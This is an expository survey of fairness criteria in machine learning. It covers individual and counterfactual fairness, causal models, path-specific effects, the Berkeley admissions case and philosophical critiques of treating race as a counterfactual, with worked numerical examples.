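Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, ask experts for the distances between a small random sample of pairs. This is too little information to protect every pair, so they require similar treatment only on average within many sets of pairs. One set might pair young homeowners in group 0 with young homeowners in group 1. For every set S in the collection, the model f must satisfy

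average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ

where τ is a small allowance for error.

How much this protects people depends on which sets are in the collection. If it contains only comparisons between whole racial groups, and one group has much better credit on average, the average distance between the groups is large. A lender could then treat unqualified members of one group better than qualified members of the other. Kim and colleagues therefore include every set that a simple computation can pick out, such as a combination of a few yes-or-no features. The number of distances they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so a million sets require about twice as many as a thousand. But if the smallest set contains 1% of the sampled pairs instead of 10%, the experts have to supply about ten times as many distances.

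An average guarantee also protects many individual pairs. If the average distance in a set is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, predictions differ by at most 0.05 on average, so at most a quarter of the pairs can have predictions more than 0.2 apart. But the guarantee doesn't show which pairs these are. An applicant also gets no protection if her subgroup is too small, or if the features that make her similar to others are too complicated for the simple computations to find.

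### How similar is similar enough?

Auditors often check whether people within a certain distance of each other get predictions within a certain tolerance. Someone has to choose the distance and the tolerance, and recent work shows how much these choices matter.

Zhao and Ng compare each person's prediction with a weighted average for similar people, so they need a cut-off for who counts as similar. If it is too small, some people have no neighbours and automatically get a perfect fairness score, because the method compares them only with themselves. If it is too large, the neighbours may not be meaningfully similar. A person's score can also change when other people join or leave the comparison group, even if her own prediction stays the same. Zhao and Ng therefore report how many people have neighbours alongside the scores.

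Audit results are hard to compare when the tolerance differs between models. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes audits that calculate the tolerance from each model's internal distances. A model can then look fairer just by spreading people further apart internally. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the tolerances ranged from 0.275 for one training method to 0.416 for another. A gap of 0.4 between two predictions would count as a violation for the first model but not for the second.

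Ding and colleagues recommend choosing one tolerance in advance and using it for every model. When they did this on a second hospital database, eICU, one method went from last of seven to first, but the best methods' scores were so close that small differences could change their order. The models also predicted several outcomes, and the audit compared predictions for different outcomes, such as death and length of stay. The rankings therefore don't show which model treats similar patients most alike, but the problem arises in any audit where the model affects its own tolerance.

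Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked people about similarity and tolerance separately. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants from the COMPAS data, and another ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants. Agreement among annotators was only moderate (0.55 and 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Sixty other respondents, half Black and half white, then saw pairs that counted as similar under the similarity metrics built from these judgments, and said whether the gap between the two risk scores was acceptable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median cut-off for an acceptable gap was 0.039 for Black respondents and 0.063 for white respondents, but the study was too small to establish that the two groups differ.

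Shah also trained models with these tolerances, using somewhat different features from those the annotators had seen. Compared with a looser tolerance of 0.10, they reduced the violation rate from 22% to 3% and accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. It was easier to pass the audit by taking the model trained with the looser tolerance and moving all its scores towards 0.5, to a tenth of their original distance from it. This removed every violation without changing any yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 0.5. The scores became almost useless as estimates of risk, with an average squared error of 0.244, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone a score of 0.5. An auditor who only checks scores against a fixed tolerance can miss unfair decisions, so the Lipschitz condition has to apply to the decisions as well.

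Shah's rules only compare people within the same community. Shah points out that they would allow a model to give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1. To prevent this, someone has to judge how similar people from different communities are, and Dwork and colleagues expected that comparison to need human judgment.

### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues in *What's fair about individual fairness* that even if all these practical problems were solved, similar treatment could not be the definition of fairness or the only test for it. His first reason is that a system can treat similar people similarly and still wrong all of them. He imagines a college that rejects everyone, and a risk tool whose makers raise every defendant's score by the same large amount for no reason.

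One can reply that these people are treated unjustly but not unfairly. Jung and colleagues mention Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after a campus protest in the 1960s that the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else. If fairness is only about how people are treated relative to each other, Fleisher's examples don't count against the Lipschitz condition. The defendants still need some other rule to protect them from inflated scores.

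Fleisher next objects that a metric learned from human judges can encode their biases. Averaging over many judges removes random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of them share, and the judges may not know they have it. Fleisher himself suggests the best reply, which is to check the results with group criteria as well. If a biased metric leads a bank to refuse many more qualified women than men, the difference will show in their true positive rates. He adds that moral philosophers also must rely on fallible intuitions, which they test against principles and theories. People could scrutinize a public metric in a similar way.

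He also argues that the principle is empty without prior moral judgments. Two universities might use software to select students who will succeed. At one, the software imitates past admissions decisions and so learns to prefer white applicants. This preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores because they have had less access to test preparation. Each university can find a metric under which it treats similar applicants similarly. Explaining why the first policy is worse requires a judgment about when race may count as a relevant difference, which the Lipschitz condition does not provide.

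The condition is still useful once people have made some of these judgments, because it extends them consistently to cases nobody has considered. If a panel decides that a is within 0.1 of b, and b within 0.1 of c, then a's and c's chances can differ by at most 20 percentage points, even if the panel never compared them. Fleisher finds this reply promising, but he notes that it makes the metric a way of collecting judgments about fairness, so something else has to define fairness.

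His last objection is that no metric may exist, because some values have no common scale. An admissions committee cannot decide between two applicants with the same grades and test scores: Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the test and scores 20 points higher, but the committee still cannot decide. Fleisher infers that Bridget is at a distance of about 0 from Claire with either score. Yet the committee clearly prefers Claire with the higher score to Claire with the lower one, so the distance between these two versions of her must be noticeably larger. No metric can have these distances, because the direct distance between two points can never exceed the distance by way of a third, in this case Bridget.

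The weak step is inferring that the distance between Bridget and Claire is about 0 because the committee cannot choose between them. A committee can be torn between two applicants because they are very different, as Bridget and Claire are. A metric could therefore put them far apart and put the two versions of Claire close together, with no contradiction. Jung and colleagues' method also allows this, since a judge can answer "no constraint" for Bridget and Claire. But the criterion then doesn't limit the difference in their chances of admission, so if the committee gives Claire a much better chance, Bridget cannot use Claire's admission to show that it treated her unfairly.

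## What does counterfactual fairness require?

Counterfactual fairness compares an applicant with herself in another group, so it needs a causal model instead of a similarity metric.

### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a prediction Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x in group a, every possible prediction y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

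The subscript A←a′ means that we set A to a′ and carry through all the effects of that change. The part after the bar is the same on both sides because both describe the same person, with actual features x and actual group a. The left side is the probability that she gets prediction y in her own group, and the right side is the probability that she would have gotten it in group a′. The definition uses probabilities because her features and group often leave some doubt about her background variables U.

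Counterfactual fairness doesn't require accuracy, so a bank that refuses everyone satisfies it. It must hold for every person, which makes it stricter than a rule about average effects. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives an extreme example in which changing anyone's race would reverse the prediction about them. If half the population would gain from the change and half would lose, race has no effect on average, even though it affects every prediction.

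### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

Suppose one feature X depends on the protected attribute and one background variable:

X = αA + βU

Take α = 3 and β = 2, and a person in group 1 with X = 7. Finding out what her X would have been in group 0 takes three steps:

1. Abduction: work out her background variable from what we know about her. U = (X − αA)/β = (7 − 3)/2 = 2.
2. Action: set A to 0 in the model.
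3. Prediction: recompute everything that depends on A, keeping her U. X = 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4.

Here X and A determine U exactly. If the equation had two background variables, many combinations of their values would fit X = 7. Abduction would then give a probability for each combination, and the last two steps would give a distribution of counterfactual values instead of a single number.

### The red car

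Kusner and colleagues use car insurance to show what the definition rules out. Some people drive aggressively (U), which makes them prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race (A = 1) also like red cars more than others do, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents. The insurer sees the car's colour and the driver's race but not the aggressiveness.

To put numbers on this, let X measure how red the car is, with the same equation as before, and let Y be the driver's claims in dollars above or below the average:

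X = 3A + 2U

Y = 100U

Assume that half the drivers belong to each group and that U has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both. An insurer that leaves out race and fits a straight line to X alone gets a slope of Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 200/6.25 = 32, and predicts 32X − 48. An insurer that uses both X and A does better. Since U = (X − 3A)/2, claims are exactly

Y = 100U = 50X − 150A

and least-squares regression finds these coefficients. In general symbols, with Y = γU, the prediction is (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A. Substituting αA + βU for X makes the two terms in A cancel and leaves γU, which doesn't change with A.

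| | X | U | Actual claims | Predicted from X alone | Predicted from X and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in group 1 | 7 | 2 | $200 | $176 | $200 |
| The same driver, had she been in group 0 | 4 | 2 | $200 | $80 | $200 |
| Another driver, in group 0 | 7 | 3.5 | $350 | $176 | $350 |

The insurer that ignores race charges the first driver $96 more than it would have if she were in group 0, because her car would then have been less red. It also charges group 1 an average of $96 more than group 0, although the two groups cause the same claims, so fairness through unawareness creates the unfairness here.

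The insurer that uses race avoids this. A red car can reflect aggressive driving, group membership or both, and the insurer needs to know the driver's group to tell how much each contributes. So a counterfactually fair model may have to take the protected attribute as an input. For equally red cars, it then charges $200 to the driver in group 1 and $350 to the driver in group 0. This model would fail the cruder test that switches A in the file and leaves the car unchanged, while the one that ignores race would pass.

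Adding race to an ordinary regression works here only because race has no effect on claims. Suppose red cars cost more to repair, so that Y = 100U + 20X. Regression on X and A still predicts claims perfectly, but the prediction is 140U + 60A, so a driver in group 1 pays $60 more than she would have in group 0. Kusner and colleagues find the same problem in predicting arrests by neighbourhood, because segregated housing affects where people live and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests.

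The remedy is to work out U and then predict from U alone. In the repair example, this gives 140U + 30. Group 1 then pays $30 less than its claims on average, and group 0 pays $30 more. Race causes the extra repair costs through the car, so the criterion doesn't allow the insurer to pass them on to the people who incur them.

### Inputs that are always safe

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to make the prediction a function only of variables that are not descendants of A, where A counts as a descendant of itself. Kusner and colleagues prove in a lemma that any such prediction is counterfactually fair.

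To see why, take any variable W that is not a descendant of A. The action step directly changes only A. W depends on its direct causes, which depend on their own causes, and so on back to the background variables. None of these can be A or a descendant of A, since W would then be a descendant too. The background variables keep their values from the abduction step, so W is the same whichever group A is set to. A predictor that uses only such variables therefore gives the same output. If abduction leaves several possible values of U, the argument applies to each, so the two distributions of the prediction are equal.

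The converse is false. The fair insurer's formula, 50X − 150A, uses both A and one of its descendants, but their effects cancel. Exact cancellation is unusual, so in practice people mostly rely on the lemma.

The lemma also lets a model use anything that causes A. If a child's race is protected and the mother's race influences it, a model could use the mother's race, because it is not a descendant of the child's. Kusner and colleagues reply that the problem is the list of protected attributes, which should include the causes of everything on it.

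### Three levels of assumptions

How much a fair model can use depends on how much its builders are willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Level | What the builders assume | What the model predicts from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which recorded features are not descendants of A | Those features only |
| 2 | Unobserved background variables that influence the features, with some randomness | The probable values of the background variables, given the person's features and group |
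| 3 | Equations that fix every feature exactly, for example a group effect plus an individual error term | The error terms, calculated from the data |

Level 1 needs the weakest assumptions, but it often leaves few or no usable features because race and sex affect so much of a person's life. At level 2, a computer draws many plausible values of U for each person in the training data and fits a model that predicts Y from these values. For a new applicant, it again draws values of U and averages the predictions. Level 3 keeps more information about each person because everything the group doesn't explain goes into the error term.

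With a simple additive error, the level 3 equations imply that a change of group would move everyone's feature by the same amount. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with the weaker assumption that a higher error term always means a higher value of the feature. People then keep their rank when they change groups, so a patient whose reported pain is at the 70th percentile of her group would be at the 70th percentile of the other group. The paper applies the method to a 12-week programme for patients at risk of misusing opioids, in which software decides each week who gets an automated call and who gets a call from a counsellor. Hispanic patients may report less pain for cultural reasons, so software that uses these reports uncorrected could deny them calls from a counsellor. Each week's decision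 also affects the next week's data, so the method has to repeat the correction every week.

If the causal model is wrong, the estimated background variables can reveal the group. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, generated data with a nonlinear effect of A and fitted a linear model to it. The error terms included the part of the effect that the linear model missed, so they differed between the groups, and a prediction based on them would have differed too. To reduce these differences, Chiappa and Gillam add a penalty during training that pushes the two groups' estimated background variables towards the same distribution. Kusner and colleagues had argued that such penalties are unnecessary when the causal model is correct and cannot fix a wrong one. Both points seem right, but checking whether the estimates differ by group is still useful when the model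 is uncertain.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried levels 2 and 3 on survey data from 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted a student's average grade in the first year from her entrance exam score (LSAT) and her earlier grade-point average (GPA). They believed that race and sex affect all three measures through social factors, so they had no variables to use at level 1.

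For level 2, they assumed that each student has an unobserved amount of "knowledge", K, which raises all three results:

```
K (knowledge) ───► GPA, LSAT, first-year grade
race, sex     ───► GPA, LSAT, first-year grade
```

They estimated K for each student and predicted the first-year grade from K alone. For level 3, they predicted GPA and LSAT from race and sex, and kept the part of each that these predictions missed. A student whose LSAT score is five points above the average for her race and sex, for example, gets credit for the five points but not for the average. They trained on 80% of the students and measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE), for which lower is better, on the rest:

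| Model | Predicts from | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Latent knowledge (level 2) | Estimated K | 0.929 |
| Additive errors (level 3) | The parts of GPA and LSAT that race and sex don't explain | 0.918 |

The two fair models had errors 6.4% and 5.2% larger than the full model's. Part of this increase is an intended result of the criterion. Under the experiment's assumptions, race and sex also affect the first-year grades used to measure the errors, so a model that removes these effects has to predict the grades less well.

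Kusner and colleagues tested the other two models for fairness by assuming their own level 2 model was true. They used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex and then with a different race or sex, and compared each tested model's predictions for the two versions. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had hardly any effect on GPA or LSAT in the fitted level 2 model.

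In this test, a model that predicts from K alone passes automatically, because K doesn't depend on race or sex in the simulation. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulated data that fit the method's assumptions, to see how well the method works with a limited sample. That is a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but it cannot show that real students would have got the same predictions if they had belonged to another group. The model assumes that knowledge has the same distribution in every group, so it attributes every average difference in scores to the effects of race and sex. If one group had worse schools and learned less, the K in the model would be closer to aptitude than to knowledge.

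In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) compared Black and white students in the same data and found that predicting from K alone raised the error by 8.6% over an unconstrained model. Their method raised it by only 5.4%, because it also uses the other information in a student's scores. It ranks each student's prediction among those for students of the same race with about the same K, then replaces it with the average of the predictions at that rank for Black and white students with about that K. This method left 0.9% of the unconstrained model's measured unfairness, compared with 0.15% for the model that used K alone.

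When Generali Lince and colleagues estimated the unobserved variable with a neural network instead, both methods raised the error by less than 0.4%. But 40% of the measured unfairness remained in the model that used only the unobserved variable, and 20% remained in their own model. They also define the counterfactual student more loosely. She has the same ability, but her luck is drawn again, so a noisy neighbour who spoiled her real homework may be absent in the counterfactual. They warn that unfairness may persist if the estimated ability still depends on the protected attribute.

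### Which routes count as unfair?

So far, every effect of A on the prediction has counted as unfair, whatever route it takes through the causal graph. The standard example of why someone might object is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted 44.2% of 8,442 male applicants but 34.6% of 4,321 female applicants. The statisticians who investigated found no significant difference within departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

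```
A (sex) ──► department ──► Y (admitted)
   │                       ▲
   └───────────────────────┘
```

The lower arrow represents direct discrimination, in which a department treats men and women differently. The upper route runs through the applicant's choice of department. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that the original definition implies demographic parity in this graph, so Berkeley's decisions violate that definition even if no department discriminated.

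Kusner and colleagues therefore offer a path-specific version in their supplement. Someone first lists the routes from A to the outcome that count as unfair. Let Z be the features that lie on none of these routes, with actual values z. The prediction must then satisfy

P(Ŷ_{A←a, Z←z}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′, Z←z}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

This definition differs from the original only in that Z keeps its actual values when A changes. If only direct discrimination is unfair, the question for a rejected woman is whether a man who had applied to the same department would have got in. If every route is unfair, Z is empty and the two definitions are the same.

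The causal graph doesn't determine which routes belong on the list. Kusner and colleagues accept the route through department choice because they regard the choice as the applicant's own, even if cultural conditions influenced it. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* describes this as a judgement call that many analysts would accept. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from certain subjects, or that some departments were known to treat women badly, could reasonably judge the same route unfair. People may also disagree about just one of several features. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives the example of an admissions committee that accepts the effect of race through academic preparation but rejects its effect through test scores, which may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the test.

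Such a judgement can decide whether someone gets in. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) shows how to correct a linear model once the unfair routes are known. With invented numbers, suppose an applicant's score is

score = q + d − 2A

where q is her qualifications, A is 1 for women, and d measures how easy her department is to get into. Suppose also that being a woman lowers d by 1 on average, through the choice of department. A woman with q = 6 and d = 4 scores 8. Removing direct discrimination raises her score to 10. If the route through department choice is unfair as well, d rises to the 5 it would have been had she been a man, and her score is 11. With a cut-off of 10.5, she gets in only on the second view. On that view, the university in effect gives women a bonus for having applied to harder departments.

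Chiappa and Gillam tested a more general version of this correction, which also handles nonlinear models. They altered the decisions in data on 4,526 Berkeley applicants to favour men, so they knew how much direct discrimination the data contained. A model that used both sex and department matched 71.6% of the altered decisions, and one that used only the department matched 67.9%. Their corrected model matched 67.1%, so it lost little accuracy beyond what removing the discrimination required. The test was easy in some respects, because the data had only three variables and the researchers had added the discrimination themselves.

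Sometimes no model can remove the unfair routes while leaving the fair ones unchanged. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) proves this for cases where the unfair route is a direct effect that interacts with a fair one. Suppose an employer is allowed to reward experience but not youth, and in the data each year of experience raises pay more for younger workers than for older ones. A model that ignores age must use the same effect of experience for both groups, and its designer has to choose that effect.

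Even people who agree on which routes are unfair may be unable to tell whether anyone was discriminated against. The statistician William Kruskal objected to the original Berkeley analysis because a hidden cause, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision. Technical skill could also affect both. If only unusually strong women applied to engineering, equal admission rates there would mean that the department held women to a higher standard.

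Bhadane and colleagues allowed for hidden causes of this kind and worked out which patterns of admissions would still prove direct discrimination. They then drew a million sets of admission rates compatible with the data from the six largest departments, and none showed such a pattern. Models with and without direct discrimination can therefore both explain the Berkeley data. The researchers concluded that the fairness of the decisions is "undecidable" from the available data.

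## Can anyone know what a person would have been like in another group?

Nobody observes the same applicant as a member of both groups, so every test of counterfactual fairness needs a causal model to estimate what the applicant would have been like in the other group. Some critics object that the evidence cannot show which model is right. Others object that the question is unclear, because race and sex affect so much of a life that it is hard to say who "the same person" in another group would be. Better data could partly address the first objection, but not the second.

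### Models that fit the same data

Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, compares two equations for a feature X:

X = A + ε

X = A + ε_A

In the equation with ε, each person has a single error term, which covers everything her group does not explain and would stay the same if she were in another group. The equation with ε_A gives her a separate error term for each group, and we can learn from the data only the one for her actual group.

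Suppose each error term is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a person's two error terms have correlation ρ. Someone in group 1 has X = 3, so her error term there is 2. What X would she have had in group 0?

| Correlation ρ | Average X in group 0 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as a single error term) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If ρ is 1, whatever puts her above average in her own group would have put her just as far above average in the other. If ρ is lower, she might have lacked some of those advantages, such as a helpful mentor. The predictor Ŷ = X − A gives her a 2 in group 1. If ρ is 1, it would also have given her a 2 in group 0, so it is counterfactually fair. If ρ is 0.5, it would have given her a 1 on average in group 0, so it is not counterfactually fair.

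No experiment can determine ρ. Even if researchers could assign people to groups at random, they would see each person's X in only one group, and the results would look the same for every value of ρ. Zhang and colleagues' assumption that people keep their rank when they change groups amounts to setting ρ to 1 here. In their original paper, Kusner and colleagues called such assumptions conjectures that even experimental data on every variable generally cannot refute. Silva, a co-author of that paper, still holds this view.

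Models can also differ in their causal graphs. In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez (2026) fitted two models to German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants. Only one model had a direct arrow from gender to credit risk. The data barely favoured the arrow, since its estimated effect was only just two standard errors from zero. The models also ranked 300 test applicants about equally well. A randomly chosen good risk scored higher than a randomly chosen bad one 56.3% of the time with the arrow and 55.5% without it.

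Yet the two models made different decisions for 65 of the 300 applicants. At the same threshold, the model with the arrow approved 24% of women and 83% of men, while the model without it approved 44% of women and 61% of men. Both models barely beat chance, so a bank would be unwise to use either, and their accuracy gives it almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Hidden causes and selection

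In the earlier loan example, belonging to group 1 lowered an applicant's savings from 8 to 6, and she would have repaid in group 0. Suppose the groups are religions, and everyone follows the religion of the region where they were born. Being born in the poorer region lowers savings by 1.5, and religion lowers them by only 0.5. The data are the same as before, but changing her religion alone would raise her savings only to 6.5. Her savings and thrift would add to 8.5, short of the 9 she needs to repay. A bank that predicted perfectly would refuse her in either group, so its refusal would no longer violate counterfactual fairness.

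The region of birth is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded common cause that distorts the apparent effect of one variable on another. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Kilbertus and colleagues (2019) for this problem. The method keeps the causal graph fixed, varies how strongly hidden causes correlate the background variables, and bounds the resulting unfairness. An auditor can use it to work out how much confounding would overturn a verdict, but not how much there is.

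Selection into the data can cause a similar problem. Most models in this field assume that the background variables have the same distribution in every group. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that researchers normally make such an assumption only in randomized trials, where they assign treatment at random. For the law school data, the assumption implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college and taken the LSAT, and their results would have looked just like those of the women who did apply. This would almost certainly have been false in the 1950s, when few women had access to college.

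Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 among both men and women, and sex has no effect on them. Men apply if they score at least 4, but women apply only if they score at least 6, because people discourage them from a career in law. Male applicants then average 7 and female applicants average 8. A model that makes the usual assumption treats this difference as an effect of sex, and so implies that a woman with a score of 8 would have scored 7 as a man. A predictor that corrects for this supposed effect takes a point off every woman's score, even though the women had to overcome more to apply.

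Selection does no harm if the data cover the whole population or a random sample of it. Fawkes and colleagues also derive a test that can prove a data set unsuitable and apply it to sex in the Adult data. Women are about half of the population but only about a third of the data, so the average woman is about half as likely as the average man to be included. If the usual models were right, each woman would also be about half as likely to be included as she would have been as a man, so her chance of inclusion could not exceed about 48%. But the data set includes everyone in the census who met certain fixed rules, such as earning more than $100 a year, so a woman who met them was certain to be included. The usual models therefore cannot give the right counterfactuals about sex for these data, although published experiments on path-specific fairness relied on them.

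Fawkes and colleagues also imagine a law school applicant whose disability halves the time she can study. She is probably exceptional, but the usual models would match her with an average applicant who has no disability. Silva replies that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognize her talent. Suppose she and an applicant without the disability both score 70, and the disability never improves anyone's score. She might have scored 85 without the disability, and the other applicant might have scored 55 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two scores gives her 77.5 and the other applicant 62.5.

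This shows that the definition can handle such a case, but someone has to know how much the disability lowers scores. A model fitted only to applicants may misestimate this, just as the model above misestimated the effect of sex. Silva does not dispute the wider point, and calls selection bias "an extremely important aspect of modeling".

### Working without a single trusted model

If nobody knows which causal model is right, a designer could try to be fair under all the plausible ones, but exact fairness under several models soon becomes impossible for any useful predictor. Suppose one model implies that belonging to group 1 lowers savings by 2, and another that it lowers them by 1. An applicant in group 1 with savings of 6 must then get the same prediction as people in group 0 with savings of 8 and of 7. Those two people must therefore get the same prediction as each other, and so must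 any two people in group 0 whose savings differ by 1. As the designer adds more models, the only predictors left are those that treat everyone alike.

Russell, Kusner and colleagues, in *When Worlds Collide*, therefore allow predictions to change by up to a small tolerance. During training, they penalize larger changes under any of the causal models, and they increase the penalty until predictions for at least 95% of people stay within the tolerance under every model. On the law school data, they used the model based on knowledge and the one based on additive errors together, and predictions became less accurate as they tightened the tolerance. On the COMPAS data, even their stricter predictors clearly beat a constant prediction. But a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper pointed out that someone still has to supply a finite list of candidate models.

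It may be hard to combine the views of several experts into one model. Suppose three experts draw these graphs:

```
Expert 1:  job     ──► savings ──► health
Expert 2:  savings ──► health  ──► job
Expert 3:  health  ──► job     ──► savings
```

Two of the three experts support each of the arrows from job to savings, from savings to health and from health to job. Together they form a circle, which a causal graph must not contain. Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, cite a theorem that, with three or more variables, every method of combining graphs has at least one of these defects: it can fail on some sets of graphs, produce circles, decide an arrow by something other than the experts' views on it, or copy one expert. They accept a method that considers the arrows nearest the prediction first and leaves out any that would complete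 a circle, so the combined graph depends partly on the order in which the method considers the arrows.

Sometimes a designer can manage with a partly known causal graph. Algorithms that learn causal graphs from data usually leave the direction of some arrows open. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how to sort features into those that are descendants of the protected attribute whichever way these arrows point, those that never are, and those that might be. A predictor can safely use the features that are never descendants. If nothing else in the graph causes the attribute, which is plausible for sex at birth, this works as well as knowing the full graph.

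This approach also avoids the problem of ρ, because it never has to work out what anyone's features would have been. But like Kusner and colleagues' level 1, it may leave few features to use. Zuo and colleagues also assume no hidden confounding or selection bias, so their method cannot overcome Fawkes and colleagues' objection.

Another option is to report a range. In the example with two error terms, someone confident that ρ is between 0.5 and 1 can conclude that the average X in group 0 would have been between 1 and 2. Silva would like to see more work on such bounds. They reflect the uncertainty better than a single number does, but they may be too wide to show whether a decision was fair.

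Valério and colleagues put ranges on the results of a whole audit. They draw repeated samples from the data, run an algorithm that proposes causal graphs for each sample, and fit a model to every proposed graph. For each model, they count how many predictions would change if people belonged to the other group. The auditor can also forbid certain arrows. In a test on artificial data with two features, they got these results for a logistic regression:

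| What the auditor assumes | Negative predictions that would turn positive | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60% |
| Neither feature affects group membership | 57.9% | 50% to 66.7% |
| Group membership has no direct effect on one of the features | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

The last two rows cannot both be right, yet both intervals are fairly narrow. An interval covers only the graphs that the auditor's assumptions allow, so a false assumption can make a wrong verdict look certain.

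On the COMPAS data, Valério and colleagues assumed that criminal records cannot affect race, age or sex, and that these three do not affect one another. Under these assumptions, 26.5% of the white defendants whom a logistic regression predicted would not reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend had they been Black (interval 24.5% to 29.1%). On the Adult data, a similar assumption led to a confident finding of unfairness to women. But this method assumes no hidden variables, and the algorithm that proposes the graphs assumes no selection bias. Fawkes and colleagues showed that selection rules out the usual models for sex in these data, so the narrow intervals there deserve little trust.

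### Does the question make sense?

Fawkes and colleagues apply their test only to sex, because they doubt that race resembles a randomized treatment in any population. A child's race is correlated with her parents' education, their wealth and the neighbourhood where she is born. It is unclear whether these should change when we imagine her as a different race. Adding the parents' race to the model raises the same problem for the parents, whose race is correlated with the circumstances of their own birth.

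Some critics argue that such circumstances are part of what race is. Similarly, letting out flats is what being a landlord means, not a cause of being one. It would make no sense to ask how a landlord would live if she were not one but still let out the same flats. If being Black in the United States partly consists in having a certain position in society, asking about a white person in the same position may be a similar mistake.

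In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong because it treats race like a medical treatment that one could give to one of two otherwise identical people. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes an action and judges it, as "cruel" does. On this view, showing that race made a difference to a decision cannot establish discrimination. Establishing it requires an account of the social practices that make up racial categories and a moral theory of what is fair given those categories.

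The same worry applies to the mathematics, where an intervention changes A and leaves the model's other equations as they were. In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) doubt that an intervention can change census categories such as race, ethnicity and birthplace in this way, since people often use one to define another. According to *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggested in 2020 that researchers may need diagrams of what constitutes a category instead of causal graphs.

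Kasirzadeh and Smart consider three views of race. Skeptics hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change in a counterfactual. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that one can change a person's race separately from these social relations. One could simply switch a person's race only if race were a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on an incoherent theory of race.

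Kasirzadeh and Smart seem too quick to rule out constructivism. A constructivist can say that a woman would have had a different race if her society had classified and treated her differently from birth. This makes sense, but the change would alter her whole life, and it is hard to say what she would still have in common with the actual applicant. Kasirzadeh and Smart do not call for a ban on counterfactuals, but they want designers to state which account of race they use, whom they consulted about it, and why they hold the rest of a person fixed.

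### More specific questions

Defenders can reply that "if she had belonged to another group" is shorthand for a more specific change. Suppose a bank approves anyone with savings of at least 7.5 and never looks at group membership. An applicant in group 1 has savings of 6, and with invented numbers, three such changes might have these effects:

| What would have been different | Her savings | Decision |
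|---|---|---|
| The bank's belief about her group | 6 | Refused |
| Also how employers had treated her | 7 | Refused |
| Also her parents' wealth and education | 8 | Approved |

Each change is fairly clear, and researchers can look for evidence about its effects. Silva is therefore right to reject the argument that no aspect of race can be a cause because no single intervention changes every aspect. Silva also quotes a textbook's remark that many statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service, which has an interest in denying that race and sex affect scores on the SAT, a US college entrance test. This is less convincing, because a claim can be true even if the people making it have a motive to do so.

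Under this reply, someone must still choose between the rows, and the bank's decision violates counterfactual fairness only in the last one. They cannot make this choice from the data alone, because it depends on which disadvantages the bank ought to correct for. This supports Kohler-Hausmann's view that a judgment about discrimination requires a moral theory as well as a causal effect.

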